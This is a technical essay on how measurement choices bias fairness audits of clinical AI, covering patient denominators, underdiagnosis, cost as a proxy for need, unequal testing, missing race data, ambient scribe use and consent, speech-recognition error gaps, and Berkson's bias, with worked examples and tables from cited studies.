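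### Who counts as a patient

Auditors who count people still need a rule for who belongs in the denominator. An American medical practice has no definitive list of its patients, since people move, die or change doctors without telling it. Researchers usually include anyone with a minimum number of recent visits, and the number they choose affects how ill the population looks.

Cocoros, Ochoa and colleagues (2019), in *Denominators Matter*, measured this effect in the records of three large Massachusetts practice groups, which covered about 20% of the state's population. Over six years, 1.8 million patients made 28.2 million in-person visits, and the median time to the next visit was 46, 56 or 66 days, depending on the practice. Although 82–84% of the patients seen in 2014 came back within a year and 87–91% within two, extending the window from one year to two enlarged the denominator by 23%.

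They then estimated how common four conditions were among adults under four rules, and compared the results with a state telephone survey.

| Who counts | People | Asthma | Hypertension | Obesity | Current smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 visit in 2 years | 1,254,246 | 10.4% | 26.8% | 24.1% | 15.5% |
| At least 2 visits in 2 years | 1,113,820 | 11.5% | 29.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| At least 1 visit in 1 year | 1,018,157 | 11.8% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
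| At least 2 visits in 1 year | 867,756 | 13.0% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| Telephone survey | 8,415 | 10.3% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |

The strictest rule dropped 31% of the patients whom the loosest rule included. It raised the estimate for asthma by a quarter but hardly changed the one for smoking. Cocoros and colleagues had already adjusted the practices' figures for age, sex and race, so differences in those don't explain the pattern.

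No rule was best for every condition. The loosest came closest to the survey for asthma and obesity, while the two middle ones did better for hypertension. The survey is also imperfect, because it relies on self-reports and reaches only people who have a telephone and agree to take part. Under a strict rule, doctors know more about the patients who remain, so fewer illnesses are missing from their records. A loose rule keeps more of the people who seldom see a doctor, but also some who have died or moved away. All four rules leave out people who see no doctor.

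The rule can bias a fairness audit if it affects two groups differently. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups. One group's records come from a hospital with the loosest rule, where 10.4% of patients have asthma, and the other's from a hospital with the strictest, where 13.0% do. The false omission rates will be 2.5% and 3.2%, a ratio of 0.78. Auditors using Ferracane and Konam's threshold would report a disparity that came entirely from the hospitals' different definitions of a patient.

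### Diagnoses that nobody made

A diagnosis enters the record only if a person sees a clinician, the clinician orders the right test, the test finds the illness and someone writes it down. Auditors who use recorded diagnoses as the truth therefore count many ill people as healthy. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis.

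Even patients who see a doctor can lack the measurement that researchers need. In the American records used in *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024), 13,156 of the 23,937 patients with at least one visit never had it taken. These patients averaged 7.3 visits, compared with 19.3 for those who had the measurement.

Missed diagnoses distort some scores more than others. In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are ill, and a system works equally well in both. In each group, it finds 80 of the ill people and raises 90 false alarms. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 ill people in group 1 but only 60 in group 2, and the auditors count the other 40 as healthy.

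| | Group 1, all diagnosed | Group 2, missed cases are a random 40 | Group 2, missed cases are mostly hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 0.80 | 48/60 = 0.80 | 57/60 = 0.95 |
| False positive rate | 90/900 = 0.10 | 122/940 = 0.13 | 113/940 = 0.12 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 0.47 | 48/170 = 0.28 | 57/170 = 0.34 |
| False omission rate | 20/830 = 0.024 | 12/830 = 0.014 | 3/830 = 0.004 |

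If doctors miss cases at random, measured sensitivity is unaffected. It is too high if doctors and the system overlook the same patients, which seems likely when both rely on the same signs. The false omission rate looks better the more diagnoses doctors miss, so the underdiagnosed group appears better served. Positive predictive value looks worse, because when the system detects an illness that doctors missed, the audit counts it as a false positive.

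Wrong labels can also hide a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on photographs of faces in which researchers corrupted an increasing share of the labels and scored the models against both the corrupted and the clean labels. As the corrupted share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured against the clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Hospital auditors rarely have clean labels, so they could miss such an increase.

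### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a misleading outcome is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, software of this type covered about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year without using race, and the health systems took a high predicted cost to mean a high need for care.

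The algorithm would have passed an audit that used cost as the outcome but failed one that used health. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimated Black patients' need.

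Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic enrollment with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

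The case for using cost is that insurers record it for nearly everyone they cover, it comes in a single unit, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. But such programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on some other kinds of care, so even a manager concerned only with money might have preferred to predict avoidable costs.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it depends on diagnoses. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year, against 4.94), though more emergency visits. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in health would be larger than reported. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed a gap in the same direction as the diagnoses, so the direction of the finding is fairly secure.

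### Unequal testing

Developers often build labels from test results and count untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what happens when doctors test some groups less than others. With T = 1 for a tested patient, they define disparate censorship as a difference in overall testing rates,

P(T=1 | A=0) ≠ P(T=1 | A=1),

and undertesting as a lower testing rate among patients with the same risk of the disease. Either can occur without the other. If doctors test 20% of both groups but one group is much sicker, there is no disparate censorship, yet the sicker group is probably undertested.

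In the simulations, undertesting didn't always lead to an unfair model. When the two groups had the same risk factors and disease patterns, the model couldn't treat them differently, so the missing diagnoses affected both. When one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group created a performance gap, but undertesting the lower-risk group produced a difference in AUC of at most 0.01. A gap also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and doctors didn't account for those differences when deciding whom to test. This might happen with heart attacks, which can present differently in women and men.

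An experiment on medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) fits this account. The researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's positive training images as negative. This significantly harmed accuracy only where a model could easily tell from an image which group it came from. Both experiments scored the trained models against correct labels. In an ordinary audit, the labels used for scoring have the same errors as those used for training, so a harmful model can still look fair.

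How unequal testing is depends on the test. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor. Before any adjustment, doctors in Boston ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients'. Matching visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency reduced the difference from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. In Ann Arbor, the matched difference was 2.0 points. In the matched comparison for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, Black patients were about two points more likely than White patients to have the test at both hospitals.

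These differences are modest, and most of the raw gap in Boston seems to reflect who came in and why, but they can still matter for rarer tests. White patients in Boston had blood cultures in 10.3% of matched visits and Black patients in 9.5%, a relative difference of about 8%. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the rest, the labels would omit about 8% of Black patients' bloodstream infections.

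Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, found few of the racial differences they expected in lactate testing among 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis. Asian and Hispanic patients were about as likely as White patients to be tested on the first day, and Black patients were slightly more likely (odds ratio 1.19). Everyone in the study had already met the criteria for sepsis, which depend partly on laboratory results, so the study couldn't detect patients whose sepsis nobody had looked for.

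### Choosing among imperfect outcomes

One possible remedy is to audit only the patients whom doctors tested, since their results are known. Chang and Wiens (2024) note in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that a model trained only on tested patients can in principle learn the correct risks, but only if it has all the information that links testing to disease. Doctors usually have information that the model lacks, so the risks it learns can be badly wrong.

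*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained to read electrocardiograms from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 for predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among patients who had neither this test nor a stress test, their AUC for predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, because the patients a model ranks as safer tend to be at higher risk.

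The reversal occurs because doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have disease, so the models learned to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease, even though it indicates lower risk in untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on the ECG, had the lowest AUC (0.31), while models trained on three kinds of heart attack still had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71.

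Part of the contrast may arise because tested and untested patients were scored on different outcomes. That difference alone would be unlikely to push a useful model below 0.5, though, and the pattern was the same for deaths. Schubert and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, but their result means that a system can pass an audit of tested patients and still mislead doctors about everyone else. In this hospital, 2,437 emergency visits included catheterization and 65,854 did not.

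For untested patients, they recommend evaluating models on later events, such as deaths and emergency admissions. These events are harder to miss because they don't depend on whether a doctor ordered a particular test, but they are also cruder measures. Many missed illnesses cause no event within 30 days, and many events have other causes. Testing a random sample of patients would give the most reliable outcome. That may be feasible for a blood test, but few ethics committees would allow it for catheterization.

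Ordinary records can contain warning signs of a flawed outcome measure, such as late diagnosis. In diseases that get worse over time, a group whose early cases go undetected will have more advanced disease at diagnosis. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a disease in which 10% of early cases progress in each period, and doctors test 10% of early cases per period in a well-monitored group but only 5% in another. With long enough follow-up, about half of the first group's cases would reach the late stage before diagnosis, compared with about two-thirds of the second group's. The researchers' correction uses such differences to estimate how many cases doctors would have found with equal testing. In the simulation, the underdiagnosed group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, but only 2% more than the corrected model predicted.

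If doctors test a group less often and a larger share of its tests come back positive, they may be waiting for stronger signs before ordering a test. The most direct check is to repeat the audit with a second outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Automated checks are less dependable. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic meant to distinguish faults in a model from errors in the labels, and it wrongly identified the labels as the cause in 12 of the 48 runs in one stress test. They advise using it only to guide further investigation.

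### Merged categories

Auditors may be tempted to merge small groups into broader categories. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a study of emergency departments, compares White patients with all "Non-White" patients, and Black patients with all "non-Black" patients.

Merging groups can hide a gap completely. Suppose a system finds 80% of cases among White patients, 85% of 600 cases among Black patients and 65% of 200 cases among Asian patients. In the merged non-White group, it finds (510 + 130) / 800 = 80% of cases, the same as among White patients. Comparing Black patients with all "non-Black" patients is also a problem, because the group treated as advantaged then includes other groups that the system may serve badly.

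Merging small groups makes estimates more precise. The margin of error around a score of 0.65 is about seven points with 200 cases, which is small enough to reveal a 15-point gap, but 21 points with 20 cases. Merging is easier to defend when the auditors also publish each small group's counts, so that others can pool them with data from elsewhere. Auditors can detect a bad merger by splitting the category and checking whether the score changes.

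Even detailed categories may not match between hospitals. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues found that the Boston hospital recorded "Hispanic/Latino" as a race and the Ann Arbor hospital didn't. They had to leave out Hispanic patients in Boston, while similar patients in Ann Arbor could have been counted as Black or White. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, whatever else they reported, and as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity. That rule is clear and easy to repeat, but it prevents separate analysis of people with more than one identity.

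### Missing and inferred race

Many records don't specify the patient's race. Abu Hussein and colleagues put 14.6% of their intensive care patients in a category of "others" without a specified race, more than the Black, Hispanic or Asian share. Patients or relatives usually reported race, and when they couldn't, staff filled it in.

Missing values are seldom random. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, note that members of protected groups may withhold information for fear that someone will use it against them. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI, calls this non-response bias.

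Auditors usually drop patients whose race is missing, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues did at both hospitals. This is simple, but it makes a group's score wrong if the members whose race is missing differ from the rest. Suppose a system finds 160 of 200 cases among patients recorded as belonging to group B, and 30 of 50 among members of the group whose race is missing. The audit will report a sensitivity of 0.80, but the true figure is 190/250 = 0.76. Auditors can't calculate the true figure without knowing which of the patients with missing race belong to group B, but they can score everyone with missing race as a separate group. A score well below the others would be a reason not to drop these patients.

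Auditors can also infer race, for instance from surnames and the census figures for a patient's neighbourhood. This keeps everyone in the audit and requires no new questions, but some labels will be wrong. Let a be the share of patients labelled A who really belong to group A, and b the equivalent share for group B. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with how well the system works, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

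If 90% of the patients labelled A and 70% of those labelled B are labelled correctly, a true gap of ten points between the groups will appear as six, provided the errors are unrelated to the outcome. When race is inferred, the errors probably are related to it. A Black patient whom the method labels as White is likely to live in a mostly White neighbourhood and may have better access to care than other Black patients. Those who remain in the inferred Black group would then be worse off than Black patients as a whole, which could make the gap look too large. Auditors can check the method on patients who reported their race, although these patients may differ from those who didn't.

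### Which groups developers choose

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024. Ninety percent used demographic groups, most often sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socioeconomic variables such as insurance, income or education, 14% used clinical variables and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the studies came from researchers already interested in fairness, and developers in general may look at fewer groups.

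Auditors have good reasons to start with sex, race and age. The law protects these characteristics, hospitals record them routinely, and there is long-standing evidence of unequal treatment. Mahamadou and colleagues argue that this habit overlooks people at risk from a particular system. At Stanford Health Care, they asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers who might be harmed by three AI tools, which dealt with unnecessary blood tests, a rare heart condition and hospital readmissions. The answers yielded 11 groups, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Interviews can't show that a tool fails these groups, and a hospital may not record who belongs to them, but the answers give auditors a reason to collect that information.

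Defining groups by the variables that matter most to the model's predictions is a poorer alternative. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models*, a study that predicted return visits to an emergency department, did this with age, urgency and diagnosis. The method is convenient because these data are complete for every patient, but a system can fail people for reasons its inputs don't record, such as the language they speak.

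None of the 73 studies grouped patients by language or by how often they had seen a doctor, though hospitals could work out the number of visits from records they already hold.

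## Tracing who is missing from the data

An illness appears in an audit of recorded visits only if the person who has it gets through a series of steps. The person must:

1. seek care;
2. attend the appointment;
3. see a clinician whose hospital or clinic has recording software;
4. have a visit that the clinician chooses to record, and agree to the recording;
5. speak in a way that the software can transcribe;
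6. have a medical record complete enough to analyse;
7. meet the researchers' rules for inclusion.

Audits of ordinary hospital records don't involve recording or transcription, but the other steps still apply. A group's share of the data can shrink at any step, and the members who remain can become less and less like those who dropped out.

### Seeking care and attending

People who never contact a hospital are the first to go missing from its data and the hardest to count, because it has no record of them. Household surveys fill part of this gap. The US National Health Interview Survey, for example, asks people whether they delayed medical care or went without it because of the cost, and auditors can compare the answers by income, insurance and ethnicity. Such surveys still undercount unmet need, since people who don't know they have diabetes won't report going without treatment for it.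 They also can't show how well an AI system would have worked for the people who stayed away.

Cost is only one reason people miss care. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024) cites research on distance from hospitals, distrust of the health system and lack of insurance, and Ferracane and Konam mention fear of losing a job over time off. The reason affects who is missing from the data. Distance removes rural patients with many kinds of illness, while cost probably removes mild cases first, because people are more willing to go into debt for an emergency than for a cough.

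A dataset of completed visits omits patients who miss their appointments, but hospitals can count these patients from their scheduling systems.

The people who do arrive differ from one institution to the next. In *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) use "catchment" to mean the population that a record system captures. They compare two imaginary studies in the same city, one at a community health centre and one at a large academic hospital, and expect different estimates of how common a disease is. Each estimate can be right for the institution's own patients, but it is a mistake to apply it to the whole city.

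### Later first visits and fewer follow-ups

Chiang and colleagues estimated how much less often some groups see a doctor than others who are equally ill. Raw visit counts don't measure this, because sicker people go more often. If one group's greater illness would lead to 11% more visits, but its members went 10% less often than equally ill people in another group, the two groups would make about the same number of visits (1.11 × 0.90 ≈ 1.00).

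Their model treats severity as a hidden quantity that rises at a steady rate after a patient's first visit:

Z(t) = Z(0) + R × t

Here Z(0) is severity at the first visit, R is the rate of progression and t is time. Test results give a noisy reading of Z. The expected rate of visits, λ, depends on both severity and group:

log λ(t) = β₀ + β₁ × Z(t) + β(group)

The last term is zero for a reference group. If it is −0.105 for another group, that group's members visit 10% less often than equally ill members of the reference group, because e^(−0.105) is 0.90. Severity at the first visit and the rate of progression can also vary by group in the model.

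Chiang and colleagues fitted the model to the records of 2,942 patients in the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system from 2012 to 2020. All had a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The model estimated severity from four measurements: the share of blood pumped out per beat, the level of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, blood pressure and heart rate.

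Black patients saw healthcare providers 10% less often than White patients at the same severity. Black and Asian patients were also sicker than White patients at their first visit. At the average rate of progression, Black patients first came 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. These figures were calculated from severity, not from observed delays, and faster progression before the first visit would produce the same result.

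A model that ignores these differences underestimates how ill the underserved group is. Suppose two patients have the same ambiguous test results, and one belongs to a group whose members usually seek care late. That patient is more likely to be seriously ill, but a model that assumes everyone seeks care at the same stage pulls both estimates towards the same average. When people who rarely see a doctor do come in, the visit is also a stronger sign of illness than it is for other patients, and a month without a visit is weaker evidence that they are well.

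Chiang and colleagues ran simulations with known severity and measured errors in standard deviations of the reference group's first-visit severity. Ignoring differences in first-visit severity made the underserved group appear 0.89 less ill than it was and the other group 1.02 more ill. Ignoring differences in visit frequency produced errors of 0.37 and 0.33 in the same directions. The full model's average errors were 0.02 or less, but the simulated data were generated from its own assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

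On the real records, the simpler model gave White patients higher severity estimates than the full model did, and gave every other group lower ones. It also placed fewer visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the highest-risk quarter.

True severity is unknown for real patients, so this comparison can't prove which model is right. The full model assumes that a given test result indicates the same severity in every group. Without that assumption, the data can't separate a difference in illness from a difference in what the tests measure. The researchers also kept only patients who probably received most of their heart care within the one hospital system. This was sensible, because visits elsewhere would have looked like missed care, but it removed people with scattered care along with those who had none. The full difference in access could therefore be larger than 10%.

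### Where recording software is in use

Patients who reach a doctor can enter a set of recorded conversations only if the clinic has an ambient scribe. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) gives figures for 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's most common electronic record system. In June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) had an ambient scribe or were introducing one. Abridge, the company whose classifier Ferracane and Konam audited, made one of the three most common products.

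The percentages below are adjusted for the hospitals' other characteristics.

| Type of hospital | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 70.2% |
| Government-owned | 45.0% |
| For-profit | 28.8% |
| Metropolitan | 64.7% |
| Outside metropolitan areas | 54.3% |
| Highest quarter by operating margin | 67.6% |
| Lowest quarter by operating margin | 58.0% |
| Receives extra payments for treating many low-income patients | 64.3% |
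| Does not receive them | 57.8% |

Richer hospitals were more likely to have a scribe, but so were hospitals with many low-income patients. Recorded visits therefore do not necessarily leave out poor patients at this step. Rural patients and those who depend on public hospitals are more likely to be missing.

These figures probably overstate use, because the researchers counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had adopted a scribe, even if that hospital hadn't yet received it. The figures also describe hospitals, not patients, so they don't show what share of each group's visits takes place where a scribe is available. The analysis left out the other 58% of US hospitals, which used different record systems.

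### Which visits clinicians record

Clinicians who have AI scribes don't always use them. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study in which only 32% of the more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes used them in more than half of their visits.

The most detailed figures on which patients are recorded come from one emergency department at Stanford. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied 10,344 visits between February 2025 and March 2026. The 100 doctors involved could use the scribe whenever they liked, and did so in 18.2% of visits. Dividing the recorded visits by all visits of each kind gives these rates:

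| Patients | Visits | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Needed an interpreter | 2,187 | 16.9% |
| Didn't need an interpreter | 8,157 | 18.5% |
| Second-highest level of urgency | 1,042 | 11.4% |
| Middle level of urgency | 5,632 | 18.6% |
| Arrived by ambulance | 752 | 9.3% |
| Arrived on their own | 9,583 | 18.9% |
| Treated in the main department | 2,654 | 9.6% |
| Seen by a doctor over video | 1,424 | 39.7% |

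The difference for patients who needed an interpreter could be due to chance. The differences by urgency and place of treatment are much larger, and none of the eight patients at the highest level of urgency were recorded. If auditors used these recordings to represent the whole department, their sample would have about the right mix of languages but too few seriously ill patients.

Other evidence suggests that scribe use differs little between groups of patients. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at the same National Academies workshop as Lee in April 2026 (*AI in Clinical Practice*). Yazdany reported on a slide that scribe use "does not vary by patient", citing a conference abstract by Ostrer and colleagues. An abstract is weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the Stanford figures on language.

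In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, however, doctors said the software's poor performance with patients who don't speak English was a barrier to using it. The small difference found at Stanford may not hold at hospitals where interpreters are harder to find or the software handles fewer languages.

### Who agrees to be recorded

Patients can refuse the use of an ambient AI scribe, but researchers have seldom recorded who does. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* lists documenting refusals and the reasons for them as a task for future research.

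The closest large study is about cameras and microphones in hospital rooms, not scribes. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, examined the consent records of 9,522 patients at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida. Of these patients, 95.8% agreed, 1.9% refused or later withdrew, and the rest had no usable answer on file. The refusal rate was 3.7% among Black patients and 1.7% among White patients.

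This difference barely changes the make-up of the sample. Black patients were 10.7% of those approached and 10.5% of those who agreed. The difference would matter more if the people who refused had unusual reasons for being in hospital or a history of poor treatment. Patients under 45 were the most likely to refuse (3.2%), while those aged 75 or over were the most likely to have no usable answer (3.3%), perhaps because some were too ill or confused to give one.

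Surveys suggest more reluctance. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, 18.9% of 2,202 Stanford patients surveyed after a visit with a scribe said they wouldn't want their clinician to use it again. That is ten times the refusal rate at the Mayo hospital, although the technology and the question were different. Patients there usually saw the consent form during registration, and Godsey and colleagues acknowledge that some may have signed it as a routine step or feared that refusing would affect their care.

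The surveys also have selection problems. About 60% of the Stanford respondents were 70 or older, and only 4% were Black. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, a survey at UC Davis Health with a completion rate of about 21%, White patients were 69% of respondents but 37% of the clinic population. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, more than 80% of the 103 patients had a college degree. Patients who distrust recording devices may also be less likely to answer surveys about them.

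Consent can also involve more than one decision. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that some doctors avoided introducing the scribe at certain visits. It also reports that patients may ask doctors to turn the scribe off partway through, or may hold back when talking about mental or sexual health. Such a visit can count as recorded even though its most sensitive part is missing. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that some emergency department patients can't consent at all because they are confused or have a breathing tube.

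### Whose speech the software gets wrong

Researchers usually measure transcription by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap remained when the two groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems handled the sound of their speech rather than from their word choice.

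Newer systems make far fewer errors but haven't closed the gap. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, and the difference from White speakers was statistically significant in eight. The two models below show why the choice of measure matters.

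| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Whisper looks fairer by either comparison, but Qwen made fewer errors for both groups. An auditor who reported only the ratio would steer a clinic towards the model that makes more errors for Black patients. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the relative gap.

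Whisper had a different problem with Indian-accented speech. It added words nobody had said, equal to 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with about 1% for American accents. Some were endless repetitions, which an auditor would notice, but others were plausible phrases with a different meaning.

Gaps in errors between accents aren't reliably shrinking over time. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese English, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. With only 16 systems, the test could detect only a strong trend, so the gaps in the other six datasets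 could be narrowing slowly. The reported gaps are also larger than most speakers would experience, because they are based on the accent with the most errors in each dataset.

In most of these recordings, people read aloud in reasonable conditions. Medical visits add interruptions, drug names and background noise. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites a German study by Just and colleagues that found higher error rates in a clinical sample for speakers born outside Germany. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but it did find that the scribe's summaries were worse when patients switched between languages.

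AI scribes can also carry interpreters' mistakes into clinical notes, as *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found in simulated visits. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, so they show little about how often this happens in practice.

If auditors discard the speech software's bad transcripts, they remove the patients it serves worst, and the system looks fairer than it is. Replacing those transcripts with human ones keeps the patients in the audit but tests only the steps after transcription. If patients will receive the output of the whole product, auditors should keep the software's own transcripts and count the resulting errors against the product.

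### Incomplete records

Many audits also need information from the patient's medical record, such as past diagnoses or insurance. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein describe a study by Weiskopf and colleagues in which fewer than half of the records were complete enough for research.

Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, summarises a 2022 study of children with asthma by Juhn and colleagues, in which records were missing for 41% of the children from poorer families and 24% of those from better-off families. The study's prediction models also had an error rate about 35% higher for the poorest quarter of children than for the rest.

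Differences by race and language can be larger still. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, checked whether the records of 522,105 primary care patients in Utah and New York included information on family history of cancer. Hospitals use this information to decide whom to offer genetic counselling. In Utah, the records included it for 43% of White patients and 17% of Black patients, and for 40% of patients who preferred English and 18% of those who preferred Spanish.

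The next table shows what would happen if auditors kept only patients with this information.

| | Utah, all patients | Utah, with information | New York, all patients | New York, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 67.6% | 73.9% | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| Black | 2.4% | 1.1% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Preferred Spanish | 4.2% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Requiring just one field, family history, would cut Spanish speakers' share of the data by about half in both places, even though all these patients had seen a primary care doctor within three years. This may be an extreme case, because family history takes time to ask about and some patients don't know it. Blood pressure would probably show smaller differences.

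Missing information doesn't always mean a patient was neglected. In Utah, 93% of patients with no recorded race had some family history on file, compared with 71% of White patients. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues don't explain the difference, but auditors who drop patients without a recorded race would mostly be dropping people who have family history on file.

### More visits, more diagnoses

Records grow with each visit, so patients who visit often appear to have more illnesses than equally ill people who seldom do. Researchers call this informed (or informative) presence. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a related pattern, in which people in poorer health have more data recorded about them.

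Suppose a doctor has a 20% chance of noticing and recording a patient's condition at each visit. After m visits, the chance that it is in the record is

1 − 0.8^m

If two groups are equally ill but one makes two visits per person and the other eight, the records will show the disease in 36% of the ill people in the first group and 83% in the second. The second group will therefore seem to have more than twice as much disease.

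Informed presence can also make unrelated conditions appear linked. Suppose two independent conditions each affect 20% of people. If half the patients make two visits and half make eight, the two diagnoses will appear together about 16% more often than expected by chance, because patients who visit more often are more likely to have both conditions recorded.

Disadvantaged groups don't always have shorter records. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, a study of 13 million clinical notes about 1.5 million patients, reports enough detail to compare each group's share of patients with its share of notes:

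| | Share of patients | Share of notes | Notes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.6% | 56.9% | 8.4 |
| Black | 28.0% | 31.9% | 9.7 |
| Hispanic | 8.3% | 6.2% | 6.4 |
| Asian | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.9 |

Black patients had the most notes per person, perhaps because they were sicker or spent more time in hospital, where staff write new notes each day. Age probably explains part of the difference for Hispanic patients, since the average age across their notes was 40, compared with 57 across White patients' notes.

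Comparing patients who have made the same number of visits would solve the problem if visits were unrelated to illness, but it can mislead when one group goes to the doctor less often at the same severity, as Chiang and colleagues found for Black patients with heart failure. A member of that group with eight visits is likely to be sicker than a member of another group with eight.

### Why hospital patients can mislead

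The problem with matching on visits is a form of Berkson's bias, which the American statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946. When two things each make people more likely to enter a dataset, they appear related in the data even if they are unrelated in the population.

In an invented population of 10,000 people, conditions A and B each affect 10%, independently of each other. A hospital admits 2% of people with neither condition, 20% of those with one and 36% of those with both.

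| | People | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 100 | 36 |
| Only A | 900 | 180 |
| Only B | 900 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 162 |

In the population, B affects 10% of people whether or not they have A. Among those admitted to hospital, it affects 36 of the 216 patients with A (17%) but 180 of the 342 without A (53%). The rates differ because patients without A needed some other reason to be admitted, and for many of them that reason was B. The hospital data therefore make A falsely appear to protect people from B.

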